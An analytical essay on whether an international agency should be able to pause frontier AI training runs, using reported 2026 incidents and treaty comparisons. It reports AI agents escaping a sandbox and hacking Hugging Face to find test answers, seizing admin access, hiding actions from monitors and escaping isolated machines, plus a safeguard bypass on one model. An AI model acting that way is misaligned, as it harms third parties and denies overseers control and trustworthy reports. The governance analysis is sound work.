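Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how frontier AI is developed and deployed in ways that outsiders can verify, report and audit. If they are right, an agency could at least know which runs to stop. In 1947, the United States and the Soviet Union came fairly close to agreeing on inspection but remained far apart on who could act on the results.

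### Which proposals give real interim powers

The table compares the two MIRI drafts with the powers that the European Commission and the American government already have. It splits the November agreement in two because American and Chinese projects would have protection that other projects would not.

| | Web draft | November agreement: American or Chinese project | November agreement: project elsewhere | EU AI Act | American order of June 2026 |
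|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The agency | Technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | The same | European Commission | No inspection required |
| Who can order a stop | The agency | Technical body | Technical body | Commission, for sales in the EU | Commerce Department, for access by foreigners |
| How long it lasts | Until the agency considers the run safe | Until the technical body does, or a veto | The same | Depends on the measure | No known limit; 18 days in practice |
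| Who reviews it | No appeal against a pause; council oversees the agency | The council | The council | Court of Justice | Unclear |
| Who can cancel it alone | Nobody on the council | The project's own government, or its rival | The United States or China | No member state | The administration that issued it |
| If governments deadlock | Run stays paused | Run resumes after a veto | Run stays paused unless a council member vetoes it | Member states do not vote | No other government votes |

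The web draft gives the agency interim power over every member, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would do much the same through its network of institutes. Under either proposal, the United States and China would have to accept orders from officials they could not overrule, and under the web draft, smaller states could also outvote them.

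The November agreement treats the United States and China much as the Soviet plan would have. International staff could examine the work and report concerns, but the accused government could veto any lasting order to stop. The agreement even extends the veto to cover challenge inspections and findings of breach. It improves on the Soviet plan by requiring a rival's signature before a monitored run begins and by letting a pause take effect before anyone can veto it. An American or Chinese veto would also give at least the other government evidence that a run its own inspectors had worried about was continuing.

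For the rest of the world, the same agreement is closer to the American plan of 1946. An international authority could stop AI work, and most governments could not veto its decision. The two countries with the largest AI projects would keep a veto, even though MIRI most wants to stop their projects.

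## The argument for interim powers over AI projects, premise by premise

One of the two treaties drafted at MIRI would let an agency pause a training run before anybody had found a breach, and no state could veto the pause. The argument for such a power has five premises:

1. An AI project can do serious harm before a political body decides what to do about it.
2. The project will often belong to a state that holds a veto, or to one of its companies.
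3. Inspectors can recognise a breach well enough to act on it.
4. A short stop costs little, and the operator can resume work if the alarm was false.
5. The operator will carry out the order.

If all five premises are true, inspectors should be able to stop a run and have a reviewer judge the decision afterwards. Speed and the veto are reasons not to wait for a council, but they would not justify a stop order that inspectors gave almost at random, that ruined the operator or that everyone ignored.

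Between June and September 2026, the American government and two American companies halted AI work several times, and one company's AI agents broke into another company's systems. These events are the best evidence so far on most of the premises, although no international body ordered any of the halts.

### Five days in July

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, able to use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. They ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later concluded in a technical report that they had been looking for the answers to the test.

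| July 2026 (UTC) | Event | Days since the agents got online |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet | 0 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract the first secrets from a Hugging Face server | 3.2 |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | 3.7 |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | 5.0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 8 |
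| 20 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own agents | 12 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model responsible | 17 |

Once the agents had a foothold at Hugging Face, they took over several server clusters in under 13 hours, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

A council would have struggled to act in time. Under the test-ban treaty, the Executive Council has four days to decide whether to send inspectors. If someone had requested an inspection as soon as the agents got online, a decision under that rule could have come on 12 July, when the agents already had Hugging Face's passwords. In 1993, the IAEA's Board took 16 days to reach a decision about North Korea's waste stores.

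But nobody could have made that request on 8 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected its own data. The delay came from slow detection, so a faster vote would not have helped. An inspector with the power to stop the test would have needed to know more than OpenAI's security staff did.

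OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that reads the reasoning its models write down as they work. The company estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI was judging its own system in hindsight. If it is roughly right, someone on site would have had about a day to prevent the intrusion, which is too little time for any council to act.

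The incident is better evidence of speed than of serious harm. The agents took credentials and four private collections of source code, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. A forbidden training run is also much slower than a computer attack. If inspectors noticed a two-month run in its first week, a council would have time to vote on it. The premise is strongest for a model that is already attacking something, or for a finished model that someone is about to copy.

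### Whose project it is

OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and their rival Z.ai is based in Beijing. A political body with the same vetoes as the Security Council would therefore often judge a company from a country that holds a veto.

However, a company is distinct from its government, and in June 2026 the American government restricted two models made by an American company, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials in Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, but it does not name the office that made the request. A government willing to do this might also let an international council stop an American company, in which case its veto would not matter.

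The June order is weak evidence for that, since it did not restrict training. A government has much less reason to stop a project that puts it ahead of a rival, and even less to let the rival's diplomats vote on whether to stop it. OpenAI itself decided to hold back its Astra model that August, and a White House official told reporters that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

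The premise is right about where the projects are, but whether the host government would use its veto depends on the project. The government would almost certainly protect a military laboratory, though it might do little to protect a private company that had embarrassed it.

### What inspectors could recognise

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways states could check each other's large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for several months. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips did. Network taps could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' electricity use. Inspectors could then compare both with the operator's declaration. The other three methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the intelligence services.

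Baker and colleagues think states could eventually trust these checks. Until engineers have done much more development and testing, though, they expect that a determined government could get round the chip features, taps and sensors. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner because they need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

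Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but they say inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in.

To rule out a secret training run, inspectors subtract the chip-hours they can account for from the total available, then check whether the remainder would be enough for a violation. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 7 million of them. At the speed that MIRI's drafters assumed, a run at their legal limit takes about 288,000 chip-hours, so the remaining 200,000 would not be enough.

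The same calculation shows why large sites are harder to check. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a gap of only 1 per cent over the same month would leave 720,000 chip-hours unexplained, enough for two runs at the limit. Developers could also pool unexplained hours from several smaller sites, because they are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one run over many places.

An interim stop order requires less certainty than this, because inspectors only need good reason for suspicion. Some signs are easy to recognise, such as chips missing from the register, a locked door, or a model that has reached the internet when it should be offline. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could treat a refusal to co-operate as a violation in itself. Judging whether a half-trained model is dangerous is much harder, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing models as in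 its early stages.

In 2026, people with full access underestimated one alarm, and a government probably took another too seriously. On 27 June a security tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the company's internal network. The staff on call traced this to the same kind of test that later led to the Hugging Face attack. They also found that the agents were using a software server as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator powers over that server, so it took the server offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day.

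OpenAI's engineers found most of the relevant facts about the alarm but made the wrong decision about how to respond. A different rule could have changed that decision. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An international inspector might be no better than the engineers at judging an alarm, but could follow the same rule.

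The other alarm concerned Fable 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. The government issued its order after learning of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government lifted the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique.

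Outsiders have also found problems that a company missed. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

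The two organisations worked on OpenAI's terms. For their earlier study of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. That period begins ten days after staff decided not to stop the test. OpenAI disclosed that decision itself, but an inspector should not have to rely on the operator to choose which dates to examine.

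### What a stop costs

An operator that has to stop a training run can later continue from the last checkpoint, so it mainly loses time and the use of its chips during the halt. The halts of 2026 show that companies can survive such interruptions.

| Halt in 2026 | Who ordered it | What stopped | How long it lasted | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | US Commerce Department | Foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in practice everyone's | 18 days for Fable 5 | Anthropic, within a day |
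| July and August | OpenAI | Some training of its most advanced models | Two weeks, but longer for the largest runs | OpenAI |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and some riskier training | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it improved its security. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training jobs had continued but the largest planned runs were still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a large run restarted on 28 August. Anthropic described its own pauses in a post on 31 August.

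OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of the new environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

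These pauses were probably less disruptive than a stop order would be. OpenAI chose when to pause and kept its smaller projects going. An inspector's order might arrive in the last week of a run or just before a product launch.

A company that stops while its rivals continue may also lose customers or investors. In August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up on different release schedules just as both were preparing to go public. While Fable 5 was unavailable, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 led the rankings of models that people could use, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Eighteen days in first place is a small commercial advantage, but a general who thinks AI will decide the next war may consider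 it a significant military one.

The most disruptive of these stops affected a product on sale. Anthropic estimated that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. A small group of organisations had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses in software, and the first of them to get it back had to wait two weeks. The stop therefore made some computer systems less safe. Some disruption continued after the order ended, because the new filter blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old one did.

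An agency could avoid much of this by stopping the training run but not existing products, and by paying compensation for false alarms. Under those conditions, the premise is reasonable for a commercial project but, as with Lloyd's factories, doubtful for a military one.

### Weighing a false alarm

A simple test shows how likely an alarm has to be before a stop is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that the alarm is right, H the harm that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of a needless stop. If inspectors let the run continue, the expected loss is p × H. If they stop it, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C, because the stop is wasted only when the alarm is wrong. They should therefore stop the run if

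p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose, for illustration, that a halted project loses $10 million a day, so a needless 14-day stop costs $140 million, and that the alarm has a 5 per cent chance of being right. The expected cost of a needless stop is then 0.95 × $140 million, or $133 million. The stop is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $133 million ÷ 0.05, or $2.66 billion, of harm when the alarm is right.

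This is also what 19 needless stops would cost at $140 million each. If only one alarm in twenty is right, inspectors will order an average of 19 needless stops for each useful one, so the benefit of the useful stop has to cover the cost of the others.

| Chance that the alarm is right | H must exceed, for a 14-day stop | H must exceed, for a one-day stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $13.86 billion | $990 million |
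| 5% | $2.66 billion | $190 million |
| 20% | $560 million | $40 million |
| 50% | $140 million | $10 million |

The table suggests that inspectors should begin with a short stop. A day may be enough to establish that an alarm is false. It may instead raise the chance that the alarm is right from 5 to 20 per cent, which makes the case for stopping the project for another two weeks much stronger. But a one-day stop may also prevent less harm than a longer one, if it only delays the accident by a day.

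The test depends on inspectors estimating p honestly, but a government that wants to slow down a rival has a reason to exaggerate. The test also leaves out the risk of spying. Inspectors investigating an alarm may learn how a company trains its models, which would harm the company whether or not the alarm was right.

Repeated false alarms do more harm than the lost days alone. If one project bore all 19 needless stops, it would lose 266 days, and its owner would stop listening to the inspectors long before the last stop. Staff who have seen many false alarms may also ignore a real one.

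Some stops will also come too late. H is the harm the stop prevents, which may be much less than the harm the project does. OpenAI began stopping its tests on 20 July, a week after the agents had downloaded Hugging Face's source code. If a stop has only a one-in-four chance of coming in time, the harm at stake in the example has to be four times as large, or $10.64 billion.

The test also stops distinguishing good alarms from bad ones when H is enormous. If somebody believes that a training run could kill everyone, almost any value of p justifies stopping it. MIRI's researchers would probably accept that conclusion and ban the runs altogether. For people who think such a disaster is very unlikely, the answer depends on a number that nobody can measure. An agency would need a minimum standard of evidence as well as this calculation.

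### Who would switch the machines off

Anthropic thought the Commerce Department's order to suspend access to Fable 5 was a mistake but obeyed it at once, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This is good evidence that a company will carry out a costly order it believes is wrong.

Anthropic obeyed because the order had the force of American law. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter relied on a 2018 statute that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's bulletin, describes this as the first known use of export controls of this kind. No foreign inspector has such a law to rely on. OpenAI's pauses don't support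 the argument either, because the company chose to make them.

Promises are a poor substitute for law because companies can withdraw them. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outpaced its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, Axios reported.

A treaty could deal with companies by requiring each member state to make the agency's orders binding under its own law. A company that ignored an order would then face its own country's courts. Euratom similarly obliges national authorities to get its inspectors into a plant. Such a requirement works as long as the government wants its companies to obey. If the government is running the project or has decided to protect it, inspectors can at most give everyone else an early and unmistakable warning.

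Even a willing operator may find it hard to stop everything. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. On 29 July they found another copy from the same family and shut it down too. An inspector who orders a stop therefore needs a way to check which programs are still running, which depends on the same immature methods as finding the breach. OpenAI is building tools to halt its tests by type of task or agent, which would make a stop order from anyone easier to carry out.

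### One alarm under three rules

Suppose a Chinese company has begun a permitted 60-day training run. International inspectors work at the data centre, and China and the United States both belong to the agency's council. On day 30, a monitor indicates that the model has reached the internet. The inspectors think there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is doing something dangerous.

Under an arrangement like the Soviet plan of 1947, the inspectors would report the alarm, and the council would meet a few days later. China could veto any order to stop. Under a reversed vote like the one for Iran, a complaint would lead to a stop after 30 days unless the council voted against it. Under the third rule, the inspectors could order a 14-day stop at once, and a panel of independent experts would have to confirm or cancel it before it expired.

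| | Soviet-style council | Reversed vote, 30 days | 14-day stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| When work stops | Never, if China uses its veto | Day 60, when the run is already over | Day 30 |
| If the alarm was right | Other governments get a warning, but the run continues | The same, with a ban on later work | The model stays half-trained while inspectors test it |
| If the alarm was false | The company loses no time | The company loses no time before day 60, but may have to stay shut afterwards | The company loses up to 14 days |
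| Who can keep the project shut | Nobody, against China's veto | The United States, with its own veto | The panel |

Reversing the vote does not help if the waiting period lasts as long as the project. Iran's centrifuges would still be there after 30 days, but a training run may be finished. If governments shortened the period to three days, the United States could close an innocent Chinese project by complaining about it, then veto any attempt by the rest of the council to reopen it. China would be unlikely to sign such a treaty unless it could do the same to American projects, and then each country could shut down the other's industry.

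The stop order avoids both problems, provided that the panel is independent. If the council had to confirm the order instead, China could veto the confirmation and the run would resume on day 44. The two-week pause might still be useful, because inspectors could test a checkpoint and read the logs before anyone deleted them, and China would have to defend its veto after the results were known. If the Chinese government refused to let the company stop, the other members would learn on day 30 that it was breaking the treaty.

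At an American data centre, the United States and China would swap vetoes. The United States could protect the run under the Soviet-style rule, and China could keep it shut down under the reversed vote. The company might well stop voluntarily in either case, since OpenAI has now done so more than once, but that depends on who is running the company at the time.

### Rivals, refusals and software

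An agency that can stop a project on suspicion can also be used against a competitor. A government might pass the agency doubtful intelligence a month before a rival finishes an important model, or place its own people on the inspection team. The danger is real, as there were spies among UNSCOM's inspectors in Iraq. The power to stop work also gives officials leverage over a company. By the time Washington lifted its order on Fable 5, Anthropic had offered the government expanded early access to its new models and a share of its computing power for tests. Anthropic presented these offers partly as an extension of existing co-operation, and they may have been sensible, but companies will go a long way to co-operate with an official who can close them down. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

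Baker and colleagues suggest one protection, requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For a stop order, these could be two inspectors from different countries. If one had to come from the host country, the host would regain its veto, so the second inspector would have to come from a neutral state. Both inspectors should have to publish their reasons within a day or so. A treaty could also limit how often the agency may stop the same project without confirmation from the panel. Each of these rules would occasionally delay a necessary stop.

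The critics' strongest objection is that the great powers will refuse to join. The Soviet Union rejected a stop power in 1954, and no permanent member of the Security Council has since accepted one over its own weapons. A government that expects to win a race sees little reason to let foreigners interrupt it, and one that fears losing will suspect that the inspectors are working for the other side. Without the United States and China, the agency would supervise countries that do not have the most dangerous projects.

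Governments might be more likely to accept a narrower power. It could last 72 hours, apply equally to both countries, and depend on a short list of physical facts, such as a model reaching the internet from a site that should be offline. OpenAI already asks its own staff to pause on weaker grounds than that. The events of 2026 don't show whether a government would accept from an inspector what a company accepts from its own security team.

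Software is also harder to monitor than uranium, since permitted and forbidden work look alike on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips, which are physical objects with a narrow supply chain, rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They also suggest the limits on connection speed that reappear in MIRI's draft treaties, for example around groups of 128 chips.

Those limits would make some violations harder to commit and give inspectors something definite to check. But inspectors could not learn from them what a permitted model can do, or whether it is about to attack somebody. OpenAI reports in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that in September its test agents found ways out of protected virtual machines and ways to pass messages between isolated tasks, even though the company had just strengthened its defences. An inspector using the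 same monitoring would have to expect it to miss some incidents.
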